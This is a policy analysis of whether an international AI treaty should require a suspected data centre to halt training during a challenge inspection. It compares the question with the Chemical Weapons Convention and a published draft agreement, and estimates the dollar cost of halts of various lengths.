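# Freezing AI training for a challenge inspection: what it costs and how to prevent abuse by rivals

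## What a challenge inspection is and why a freeze could be misused

Most inspections under an arms control treaty are routine visits, on agreed terms, to sites that a member has declared. In a challenge inspection, one member suspects another of breaking the treaty and demands, at short notice, that inspectors visit a particular site, whether or not it was ever declared. The leading example is in the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which has banned chemical weapons since 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), the proceedings of an expert workshop, described the challenge inspection as a safety net under the routine visits, meant to detect and so deter secret work at undeclared plants. No CWC member has yet requested a challenge inspection.

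People who want an international agreement on AI have borrowed the idea. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists challenge inspections among the ways to find hidden AI chips. Anyone drafting such a provision has to decide whether the suspected site must also stop work while the inspectors are on their way. A freeze duty would require the site to halt some or all of its activity and leave the evidence as it is once a state has requested an inspection. For an AI developer, this could mean interrupting a computation that has run for weeks on thousands of chips, and a competitor might want that interruption regardless of what the inspectors found.

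### Who takes part

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, only a member state can request a challenge inspection. It sends the request at the same time to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, and to the Executive Council, a governing body of 41 member states. The Director-General checks that the request contains the required information, chooses the inspectors, and must notify the inspected state at least 12 hours before the team reaches the point of entry. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all council members vote within 12 hours to stop it. The requesting and inspected states cannot vote.

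The inspected state must give the team enough access to establish the facts, but it may shield installations and data unrelated to the treaty. These negotiated limits are usually called managed access. The requesting state does not inspect anything itself. It may propose an observer, and the inspected state can refuse, but the refusal is recorded in the final report. After receiving the report, the council considers whether a violation took place and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection.

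At Tucker's workshop, 28 experts from eight countries worked through an invented case that shows how such a request might come about. The United States suspects that a state-owned chemical complex in a hostile country is making nerve agents. Its evidence is a doctor's report of a conversation with a worker whose name she never learned, an intercepted telephone call about a shortage of ingredients, and infrared images of unusual activity at night. This evidence is not frivolous, but all of it could be true of an innocent factory. If inspectors find no violation, that alone therefore does not show that the requesting state acted in bad faith.

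### Why a treaty might add a freeze

The argument for a freeze starts with the delay between notice of an inspection and the inspectors' arrival. The CWC sets a minimum of twelve hours, and practical obstacles can lengthen the delay. In the workshop's scenario, the OPCW needs to send 30 inspectors, but the two airlines that serve the country can each carry only ten a day, so the full team needs at least two days to get there. If the requesting state first asks for an explanation, as the convention encourages, the other state has up to ten more days to reply and knows throughout what it is suspected of.

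A violator can use those hours or days to clean up. How much that matters depends on what inspectors hope to find. Tucker thought a "smoking gun" unlikely even at a chemical plant and expected inspectors to find, at best, a pattern of anomalies and discrepancies. A British official who presented the lessons of trial inspections at government sites similarly advised inspectors to follow audit trails and seek corroboration of whatever the host told them.

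Most of the evidence of what a data centre's chips have been doing is in computer files, such as logs, program code and saved copies of a model. An operator can delete these files in minutes or copy them to another building. The hardware is much harder to hide, since large-scale AI development needs a great deal of physical equipment in one place. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board noted in its brief *Verification of Frontier AI* that tamper-detecting power meters and network traffic monitors could show how much energy chips use and how they communicate, but not what they are computing. Inspectors who find the hardware running but the records gone may be unable to tell whether anyone broke the treaty.

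This is a strong argument for a duty to preserve records, but a weaker one for stopping the computation, because a site can in principle keep its files intact while its chips keep running. Article IX does not require a suspected chemical plant to stop work, so requiring an AI site to halt would go further than that article does.

### Training runs, checkpoints and the few who own them

A current AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. A training run is the computation that sets the weights. Many chips work in step for weeks or months, processing enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusting the weights by small amounts. Because the chips depend on each other's results, they generally have to stop together.

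The training software periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and the other information needed to resume the run. If the run stops, the developer can restart from the last checkpoint and loses only the work done since then. A freeze therefore does not destroy a training run, provided that the site has a recent checkpoint and can keep it safe. However, a violator can also take a checkpoint to other machines and resume training there while inspectors examine the idle site. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warned of a related workaround, in which developers avoid location-based verification by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction.

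Only a few companies have the machines, money and proprietary tools to carry out the largest training runs. According to the same brief, the computing power used to train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) has doubled about every six months for a decade, a roughly millionfold increase. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues point out that most frontier development takes place in the United States and China.

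Because of this concentration, a state with the intelligence services to spot a suspicious training run abroad, and the influence to press for a challenge inspection, may well be home to a direct competitor of the company it accuses. By contrast, a state that suspects a foreign chemical plant may have no commercial interest in closing it.

### How a company's interest becomes a state's

Only states can request inspections under the CWC, so a company that wanted to use a similar treaty to hurt a competitor would have to act through a government. This is a real obstacle, because the government would have to make the request in its own name, give its reasons, and accept the diplomatic consequences. Its willingness to do so would depend largely on how far it already sees the company's success as a national interest.

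In AI, security and competitiveness overlap a good deal. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November 2026 that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American AI laboratories to keep their technological lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Four days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* likewise says that countries have a growing stake in building the most capable systems, for their security as well as their competitiveness.

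This suggests that a company could get a sympathetic hearing without corrupting anyone, because officials could sincerely believe that slowing the rival serves the nation. It is not evidence that Washington or Beijing would file a false request. Officials would also know that stopping training hurts a company. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 and said it did so "at a real competitive cost". The company gave no figure, and it had a reason to stress the sacrifice because it was arguing for shared standards that would also bind its competitors.

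A freeze duty can therefore fail in two ways. If a request alone triggers the freeze, a state can halt a foreign competitor's work before anyone has examined the accusation. But waiting for a vote or solid proof gives a violator the hours it needs to move its files. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses both concerns in neighbouring paragraphs, which allow members to have an inspection carried out anywhere without delay but require them to refrain from unfounded requests. This balance was still controversial. In a January 2002 speech that Tucker reproduces, the US official John Bolton complained that some members treated challenge inspections as tantamount to an abuse of political power.

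The CWC's negotiators could favour speed because a groundless request under their treaty burdens the inspected state only with a visit of up to 84 hours, some risk to its secrets and some embarrassment. If a request also triggered a compulsory halt to AI training, the request itself would do damage, whatever the inspectors later found.

### Where AI agreements stand in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no known binding international agreement provides for challenge inspections of AI sites. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, in 2024. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* lists the treaty's main concerns as human rights, democracy, the rule of law, and transparency towards users. The convention does not give one member the right to send inspectors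 to another's data centres.

The White House accord of September 2026 is closer to the subject because the companies that carry out the largest training runs signed it. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. They promised internal monitoring, external reviews and board oversight, but *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the accord creates no legally binding rules. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that the US government was considering whether to give it legal force.

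Officials and companies met again on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. No foreign state takes part in this supervision, and nobody outside the United States gains a right to demand an inspection or a halt to training.

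In September, the presidents of the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of what they called "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gave Bessent's account of the dialogue's aims before the November round in Shenzhen: to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and alert each other to serious incidents. His list does not include inspections or limits on training.

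After Shenzhen, Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. China's state news agency, Xinhua, was vaguer, reporting only that Xi Jinping had urged Donald Trump to work with China to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

An inspection treaty would need much more than this. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, US President Trump rejected every form of global regulation that might restrain AI, as Interfax-Ukraine reported in *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. A few days later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to start discussing a common framework for managing AI risks. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* described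 the result as a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

No treaty exists to examine, so the most detailed text is a proposal by Scher and colleagues, which includes a full draft agreement with commentary. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published it in November 2025. The institute's Technical Governance Team wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until they can deal with the risk of human extinction. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will to adopt the agreement does not yet exist and that verification could leak sensitive information.

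The United States and China would lead a coalition that aims at worldwide membership. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit other states with significant influence over AI, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification. The council is deliberately small so that few parties have to agree before the terms can change. Its size creates a problem for challenge inspections that the OPCW does not have. If the agreement copied the CWC rule that neither the requesting nor the inspected state may vote, and one founder accused the other, a council of two would have nobody left to decide.

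The draft measures training runs in FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations that the chips perform:

| Size of training run | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval or monitoring |

Any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Challenge inspections are one proposed way to find chips outside these facilities, along with intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and monitoring power consumption.

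These thresholds also affect how much a false request could interrupt. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the proposed ceiling. Under the agreement they propose, the largest lawful run a freeze could interrupt would be small by the standards of late 2026, although a halt might also interrupt the everyday use of existing models. Governments and companies would more easily accept an agreement that allowed frontier training to continue under conditions, but the runs exposed to a freeze would then be far more valuable.

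## Deciding what must stop and for how long

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets a suspected chemical plant keep working during a challenge inspection, but inspectors watch what leaves it. These rules are a useful starting point for a duty to freeze AI training because they show how far negotiators would go to protect evidence without stopping work.

### What the chemical treaty secures

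In the annex, "securing the site" means monitoring its exits. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry, usually an airport, the inspected state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site by land, air or water. It can keep traffic logs, take photographs or record video, or let some of the inspectors do the recording. When the team reaches the site, it takes over the monitoring and works from within a band up to 50 metres wide around the perimeter. Inspectors may search departing vehicles, within the limits of managed access, but not people or their private cars.

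These rules make sense for a chemical plant, whose reactors are too large for an employee to carry out. But a data centre employee could walk out with a storage drive, or the site could send the same files over a network. Vehicles could also leave unrecorded for up to 24 hours, since the minimum notice is 12 hours before the team arrives and recording doesn't have to begin for another 12. The inspected state may also log off its computers to protect information unrelated to chemical weapons. An AI treaty that copied this right unchanged could let a state hide the logs that inspectors had come to see.

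Two provisions protect the plant's work. The exit procedures "may not unreasonably hamper or delay the normal operation of the facility". Under the general rules in Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex, inspectors must also avoid unnecessarily hampering or delaying operations, and they may not operate a facility themselves. If they need to see a process running, they must ask the site's representative to run it. The words "unreasonably" and "unnecessarily" allow some disruption, such as holding a lorry at the gate, but neither provision lets inspectors order production to stop.

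The negotiators did write such an order elsewhere, in Article V of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires states to cease all activity at chemical weapons production facilities immediately, except the work needed to close them. A plant that makes nerve agent is therefore already breaking the treaty by operating. A halt on request would add little to its legal duties and would mainly burden innocent plants, which may otherwise keep operating. To justify the halt, a drafter would have to show that it helps inspectors distinguish guilty plants from innocent ones, or that it prevents serious harm in the meantime.

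### How long an inspection can take

If a freeze lasts as long as the inspection, its length depends on these deadlines for an undeclared site:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The inspected state learns the location | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the point of entry |
| The inspected state starts recording exits | Within 12 hours of the team's arrival there |
| The team reaches the perimeter | Within 36 hours of arrival |
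| The team gets access to the site | Within 108 hours of arrival |
| The inspection ends | Within 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to more |

The wait for access is long because the two sides may disagree about where the perimeter runs. After the 36 hours for reaching the site, they can argue about the perimeter for up to 72 more, for a total of 108 hours.

With the minimum notice, the longest case is 12 + 108 + 84 = 204 hours, or 8.5 days. These periods run one after another because Part I of the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex defines the inspection period as starting when the team gets access, not when it arrives in the country. The definition also excludes time spent on briefings. The closing meeting, where the team hands over its preliminary findings in writing, can finish up to 24 hours after the inspection ends, which brings the total to 228 hours, or 9.5 days. Longer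 notice would extend it further.

Declared sites have a faster timetable because their perimeters are already on record. The team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of arrival, and for most types of declared site it gets access after a briefing of no more than three hours. The longest case therefore takes 12 + 24 + 3 + 84 = 123 hours, or just over five days. An AI treaty could similarly distinguish registered data centres from suspected hidden ones.

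### The halts in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on chemical weapons inspections but shortened the wait. Once the Executive Council calls for an inspection, the inspected state has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, officials from a member state may inspect both people and vehicles leaving the site. This closes one gap in the chemical rules if the officials can get to the gate in time. The inspection article does not mention data leaving over a network, and it sets no limit on how long the inspection may last.

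A suspected state would often have much more than 24 hours' warning. If the accuser first asks for clarification, the suspected state has five days to provide it. The council considers the accusation before calling for an inspection, and the draft sets no deadline for its decision. A founding member would also learn of any accusation because it sits on the council.

Nothing in the draft freezes a site because another state has requested an inspection. It does provide for halts in other circumstances:

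- The technical body can order a pause in a training run, or a class of runs, if monitoring indicates worrying capabilities or behaviour (Article IV).
- A member that discovers a run above the permitted size must report it and halt it. The run can resume only with the technical body's approval (Article IV).
- Operators must power off AI hardware if the technical body finds that current methods cannot give sufficient assurance that nobody is using it for prohibited activities. Inspectors, or other approved means, must then continually confirm that it stays off (Article VII, paragraph 3).

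Uncertainty is enough to trigger the power-off clause, even without suspicion of a violation. A rival might therefore have more success questioning the reliability of a site's monitoring than making an accusation. Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States or China could block an order against its own data centres, but a country outside the council could not. None of these halts has a fixed end date.

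### From keeping files to cutting the power

A freeze duty could require anything from keeping files to switching off the building. The options below run from the lightest to the heaviest:

| Type of freeze | What stops | What a violator could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on deletion | Only the destruction or alteration of records | Continue the prohibited run, or present records that were false from the start |
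| Saved copy, with work continuing | Computation, for as long as it takes to save the copy | Save an innocent model in place of the suspect one, or change the run afterwards |
| Halt of one run | The training run that inspectors have identified | Continue the prohibited work on the same site under another name |
| Halt of the cluster | All work on the site's AI chips, including services to users | Resume from a copied checkpoint at another site |
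| Power off | All work on the site's AI chips, as well as their electricity supply | Resume from a copied checkpoint at another site, while evidence in the idle chips' memory disappears |

Inspectors need a way to detect breaches of a ban on deletion. When the site receives notice, it could calculate a digital fingerprint of its logs and checkpoints and send this to the inspectors. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that does not reveal the files' contents but would no longer match if anyone changed them. It cannot show that the files were complete or genuine when the fingerprint was made.

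Inspectors can test a saved copy because it records the state of the run at a known moment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to check the work a developer has declared. A verifier could repeat part of that work in a data centre that both sides trust, or a secure processor attached to each AI chip could save snapshots of the chip's memory for inspectors to compare with the declared work. Neither method was ready in 2024. Scher and Thiergart called the need for mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", but thought one version of the secure processor could be ready to fit to existing chips in less than two years.

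Halting a single run is less disruptive than halting the whole cluster, but inspectors first have to know which run to stop. A developer that has mislabelled its work can direct them to the wrong one. Halting the whole cluster avoids this problem but also stops lawful work and any services that use the same chips.

Cutting the power is the easiest option to verify, because inspectors can confirm it with an electricity meter, without understanding the computation. That makes it a natural fallback when other methods fail, and Scher and colleagues use it that way. But it preserves less evidence than a halt with the power on, because the chips' working memory loses its contents without electricity. A treaty that requires a site to power off should therefore require it to save a copy of that memory first.

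All of these options have the weakness that they apply to only one site. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, and expect states that violate a ban on such runs to hide them in this way. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that developers will be able to spread training over distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. They are deliberately pessimistic here to make their conclusions robust. If the assumption is correct, freezing one building would only slow a violator with chips in many places but could completely stop an honest developer that keeps its chips together.

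Monitoring the network as well as the gates would help. Scher and Thiergart think that limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips is promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but very slow ones to the outside. The chips can still answer users' questions in text, but cannot efficiently take part in training spread over several sites. They propose this for routine verification. A treaty could impose a similar limit around a whole site as soon as the site received notice of an inspection. Copying a large model out would then be much slower while a training run continued inside. The limit would not affect copies that had already left.

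A site that kept its files, saved a copy and limited outgoing data would preserve most of the evidence that a halt would, but it could still continue the prohibited work. That matters if the model is nearly finished or a few more days of training could be dangerous, but much less if the run has months to go and inspectors will have access within a week. The case for a compulsory halt therefore depends mainly on how dangerous the work is, rather than on the need to protect records.

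### Standing inspectors as an alternative

A halt might be unnecessary if inspectors already worked inside AI companies. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would place inspectors in each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access and could read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and data on chip use. They could also question employees and use AI systems to search the records for possible violations.

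Choussat and Khoja's proposal does not include a freeze on request. If it worked as they expect, inspectors would have little need for one at the companies it covers, because they could see the evidence before anyone had reason to destroy it. They argue that this access would be simple to set up, since AI companies already keep logs of their experiments and computing jobs.

However, read-only access prevents inspectors from changing files but does not prevent the company from deleting them. Inspectors would need their own copies, or at least regular fingerprints of the files, for the logs to remain usable as evidence in a dispute.

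They would also need to know that the logs were accurate. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting for this. Suppose a site has 1,000 chips, which can provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 700,000 of those hours, only 20,000 remain for a possible violation. If a prohibited run would need far more than that, inspectors can clear the site for that month. Confirming the 700,000 hours is difficult because a false log entry looks much like a true one until someone repeats the work or examines the chips.

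Experts disagree about how soon this will be possible. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation if they introduced them immediately, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Choussat and Khoja think that such doubts come from insisting on technology that protects each side's secrets, and that human inspectors with enough access could manage without it. Scher and Thiergart partly support them, noting that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. The disagreement is largely about how much access governments would accept. Harack and colleagues assume that verification has to work even for military and intelligence uses of AI, where governments would be least willing to accept whole-lab inspection.

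Standing inspectors also cannot read the logs of a project they do not know exists. Choussat and Khoja would look for hidden projects by comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips in known projects, and by checking satellite images and electricity use. If these checks made a particular building suspect, inspectors would not already be inside it or have copies of its logs, so a challenge inspection would still be necessary, and a freeze might be too.

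This suggests different rules for different sites. At a declared company where standing inspectors keep their own copies of the logs, a halt on request would add little to the evidence, and a rival would gain most from an interruption there. A halt is easier to justify at an undeclared site. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an unmonitored cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s is already a violation, so its owner has no lawful AI work there to protect. A halt could still harm an innocent owner if the building turned out to contain ordinary computers, which is a reason to limit it to AI chips.

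### When a freeze should start and end

The duty to keep files should begin as soon as the inspected state learns of the suspicion. A site can comply immediately, and any delay gives a violator time to destroy evidence. If the accuser first asks for clarification, the duty should start then, not when it later requests an inspection. The duties to save a copy and limit outgoing data should start at the same time, although a drafter might reserve these for a formal request because they interfere more with normal work.

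A compulsory halt should start later, because it has little value until someone independent can confirm it. Before then, a violator could claim to have stopped and carry on, so the halt would burden only honest sites. The natural starting point is when the inspectors arrive at the site, by which time the council would normally have had its chance to vote against the inspection. If each step of the chemical timetable took as long as allowed, starting then would cut the longest halt from 204 hours to 156, and waiting until inspectors had access would cut it to 84. A treaty could let a power-off start earlier if trusted meters were already in place.

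If the halt began when inspectors arrived, an innocent state would also have a reason to settle any dispute over the perimeter quickly. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can delay inspectors for days while its plant keeps running.

No halt should begin unless inspectors are ready to travel. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a requesting state ask the Director-General in advance whether the staff can act immediately, but does not require it to. An AI treaty should require it, because otherwise a rival could prolong the halt by filing its request when the inspectors were busy elsewhere.

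The halt should then end automatically when the inspectors deliver their written preliminary findings, because by that point they have gathered their evidence and left the site. Waiting for someone to declare the site innocent would take too long, since even the draft final report on a chemical inspection can take 20 days. The treaty should also set a maximum number of hours for the halt, in case the findings are late. The ban on deletion could continue until the council has considered the final report.

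Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change the limits on training immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A halt could follow the same rule, with a limit in hours instead of days.

Rules for extensions are harder to write. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection can last longer than 84 hours only if the inspected state agrees. This stops an accuser from dragging out the visit, but if the same rule applied to a halt, a violator could obstruct the inspectors until time ran out. One solution is not to count hours when the inspected state withholds access that it owes. For any other extension, the inspectors could apply to the council, specifying what evidence they still needed and how long it would take to collect. The requesting state should not be able to extend the halt itself, and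 work should resume if the council did not decide in time. Council approval would not work under the draft's consensus requirement, because an accused founding member could refuse every extension.

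## Costing the pause of a large training run

Stopping a training run does not destroy it, but the chips keep costing money while they stand idle. A drafter can estimate the cost of a halt with this formula:

Cost = N × p × (T × s + L + R) + F

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of chips that stop |
| p | Cost of one chip for one hour |
| T | Length of the halt in hours |
| s | Share of the chips' time that the developer cannot put to other work |
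| L | Hours of work lost since the last checkpoint |
| R | Hours the run needs to restart |
| F | Fixed contracts that the hourly chip cost does not already cover |

Suppose 100,000 chips cost $3 an hour each and stop for 204 hours, the longest that notice, access and inspection could take under the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable. If none of the chips can do other work, the idle time costs 100,000 × $3 × 204 = $61.2 million. If the developer can redirect half of them, it costs $30.6 million. Neither figure includes what the developer loses by releasing its model later.

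The share s depends mostly on what the treaty freezes. If inspectors halt one run, the developer may be able to use the same chips for experiments or to answer customers' requests. If they halt the whole cluster, s is 1 for every chip in it. The share should also reflect what the replacement work is worth. Moving all the chips to work half as valuable as the run saves only as much as moving half of them to work of equal value.

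Rental prices give a rough idea of what chips can earn at short notice. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found in November 2026 that the newest chips typically rent for about 46% less if the provider can take them back at any time. A developer that sublet the chips from a halted run on those terms would recover a little over half of the ordinary hourly price. However, the index covers publicly posted prices, and a developer might not find renters for 100,000 chips that quickly.

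F is easy to overestimate. A rental price normally includes the building and electricity, so adding a power contract would count the same cost twice. F then consists mainly of storage, support and the salaries of people who cannot work during the halt. In one configuration of SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator*, an online tool from a semiconductor research firm, rent for 4,096 chips makes up $5.43 million of a $5.54 million monthly bill.

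Salaries used to be a larger share of AI developers' costs. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, estimated that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing a few well-known models, including GPT-4. Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026), in *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, report that many developers now spend about ten times as much on GPUs, the usual type of AI chip, as on employees. At that ratio, a pause that idled every employee and every chip would cost about a tenth more than one that idled only the chips. The added cost would be smaller in practice, because most researchers could do other work for a week.

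### Rental prices and ownership costs

The hourly cost p varies widely with the chip and the contract. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), AI developers usually secure large clusters for four or five years at a time, while smaller customers sign for a year or rent by the hour. These are some prices from 2026 for Nvidia's H100, which many companies still use for training, and for its newer B300 and the GB300 systems built around it:

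| Chip | Type of price | Dollars per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | One-year contract, March | 2.35 | SemiAnalysis |
| H100 | Posted price for reserved chips, November | 3.26 | Sarı |
| H100 | Posted price without commitment, November | 3.92 | Sarı |
| GB300 | Assumed price for a cluster of 5,184 chips, April | 4.00 | Nanos and colleagues |
| B300 | Posted price for reserved chips, November | 5.02 | Sarı |
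| B300 | Posted price without commitment, November | 9.32 | Sarı |

The $9.32 price is a poor guide to the cost of a large training run, because a developer that needs a whole data centre would not rent it by the hour at the posted price. The $4 figure is more suitable, but Nanos and colleagues assumed it to compare providers, and it may now be too low.

Prices also move quickly. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. A fixed dollar price in a treaty would soon be out of date, so it would be better to refer to a published index. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes one that combines prices from many providers every hour and rejects implausible jumps. The index covers the H100, A100 and B200, so a treaty would still need a rule for newer chips.

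If a developer owns its data centre, the cost of idle chips depends on how an accountant spreads the purchase price over time. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and another $0.9 billion a year to operate. To express this as a yearly cost, Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* spreads the investment over the life of the equipment and adds the return that investors expect. The yearly charge is about 24% of the price of the servers and network equipment and 13% of the price of the building. The total is $8.5 billion a year, or about $970,000 an hour.

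SemiAnalysis equates 100 megawatts with roughly 48,000 GB300 chips, so a one-gigawatt site would hold about 480,000. Dividing the site's hourly cost by that number gives about $2 per chip, half the $4 rental price. The result is approximate because Epoch AI modelled a site with the earlier GB200 chips. However, Cottier and colleagues also found in 2024 that estimates based on rental prices were on average about twice as high as those based on ownership.

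Renting costs more than owning because the rental price has to cover the provider's profit and the risk that its chips will sit idle or become outdated, and because providers can charge more when chips are scarce. The cost of owning depends on the purchase price and, heavily, on how long the owner expects to use the equipment. In Epoch AI's model, the site costs about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years, but $7 billion if it lasts seven. SemiAnalysis reports that some customers have renewed H100 contracts at the original price after two or three years, which suggests that chips are staying useful for longer than many analysts expected. That lowers the yearly cost of owning them while keeping rents high.

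Ownership cost measures how much of the developer's investment goes unused during a halt. The rental price is what the developer would have to pay to make up the lost work elsewhere, which is closer to its actual loss when chips are scarce. It may not be able to make up the work at any price. In early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. If the developer rents its chips, the cost is simply what it owes under its contract.

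Switching off the power during a halt saves little. Epoch AI assumes an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, average use of 71% of the site's computing capacity, and 14% extra for cooling and other overheads. On those assumptions, a one-gigawatt site uses about $68,000 of electricity an hour, or 7% of its ownership cost. A developer that has agreed to pay for a fixed amount of power would save less.

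### Halts of a day, nine days and a month

The table below applies the formula to 100,000 chips at $3 an hour and to a one-gigawatt site with 480,000 chips. It assumes that no chip can do other work and leaves out the smaller terms L, R and F.

| Length of halt | 100,000 chips at $3 | One gigawatt at $4 rent per chip | One gigawatt at ownership cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | $7.2 million | $46 million | $23 million |
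| 204 hours | $61.2 million | $392 million | $198 million |
| 30 days | $216 million | $1.38 billion | $699 million |

At the rental price, each hour of a halt at the larger site costs $1.92 million, so the total depends heavily on the rules for when the halt starts and ends. If it began only when inspectors gained access, it would last 84 hours instead of 204 and cost $161 million instead of $392 million. A halt without a fixed end could easily cost more than $392 million.

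These sums are large even for the biggest developers, but not ruinous. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Halting a one-gigawatt site for 204 hours would waste the equivalent of about 4% of that, and a 30-day halt about 14%. A smaller developer with a single site would find the loss much harder to absorb.

The cost of halting everything a leading developer runs is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitments for computing in 2026 at about $50 billion, which averages $5.7 million an hour and would make a 204-hour halt cost $1.16 billion. An estimate based on the number of chips is lower. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI has computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. At $2.35 an hour each, the same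 halt would cost $815 million. Few inspections would justify halting a whole company, but several simultaneous requests for different sites could come close to halting one.

The cost would be far lower under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Denain and Wu (2026) convert FLOP into dollars in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They divide the size of a run by the number of operations a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiply the resulting chip-hours by the hourly price. They assume that H800 chips, a version of the H100, achieve 15–35% of their maximum speed in the main phase of training and cost $1.50–$3 an hour.

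On those assumptions, the largest run the draft would permit costs between about $1.2 million and $5.6 million. If it ran for 30 days at a quarter of the chips' maximum speed, it would need about 1,560 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, a 204-hour halt would then cost roughly $640,000. A rival could therefore do little financial damage by stopping a lawful run under that draft.

### Why restarting adds little

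Developers already know how to stop and restart training because large runs often break down, and one faulty chip can hold up thousands of others. Nanos and colleagues modelled these interruptions for a cluster of 5,184 GB300 chips, with 4,096 of them working on a single run. SemiAnalysis assumes that a good provider has about one failure per 25,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, its calculator gives an interruption every 4.8 hours, or 149 a month, compared with one every 2.9 hours for a less reliable provider.

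After a failure, the operator takes 10–15 minutes in the model to notice the fault and reload the run. Nanos and colleagues estimate the work lost since the last checkpoint as half the interval between checkpoints, because a failure can come at any moment. Replacing the faulty machine takes longer, but the run can continue in the meantime if the operator keeps spare machines ready.

SemiAnalysis estimates that failures and the measures to limit them reduce a cluster's usable capacity by 6% at the best providers, 11% at the largest cloud companies and 21% at weaker providers. With other settings, the online calculator gives losses of 13.5% and 28%. All these figures depend on assumptions drawn from SemiAnalysis's tests and customer interviews, so they show the likely scale of the problem rather than what happened in a particular run.

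A 24-hour freeze takes up 3.3% of a 30-day month, which is less time than even the best provider in this model loses to ordinary failures. A 204-hour freeze takes up 28%, about as much as the worst case in the calculator. A developer would notice either freeze, but the shorter one would be well within the disruption that developers already plan for.

A halt for an inspection is also simpler than a breakdown, because nobody has to find a fault or replace a machine. If the site saves a checkpoint every hour, it loses half an hour of work on average, and reloading the run takes perhaps another 15 minutes. For 100,000 chips at $3 an hour, those 45 minutes cost $225,000, less than 0.4% of the $61.2 million idle cost. In a 24-hour halt, they would add 3% to the idle cost.

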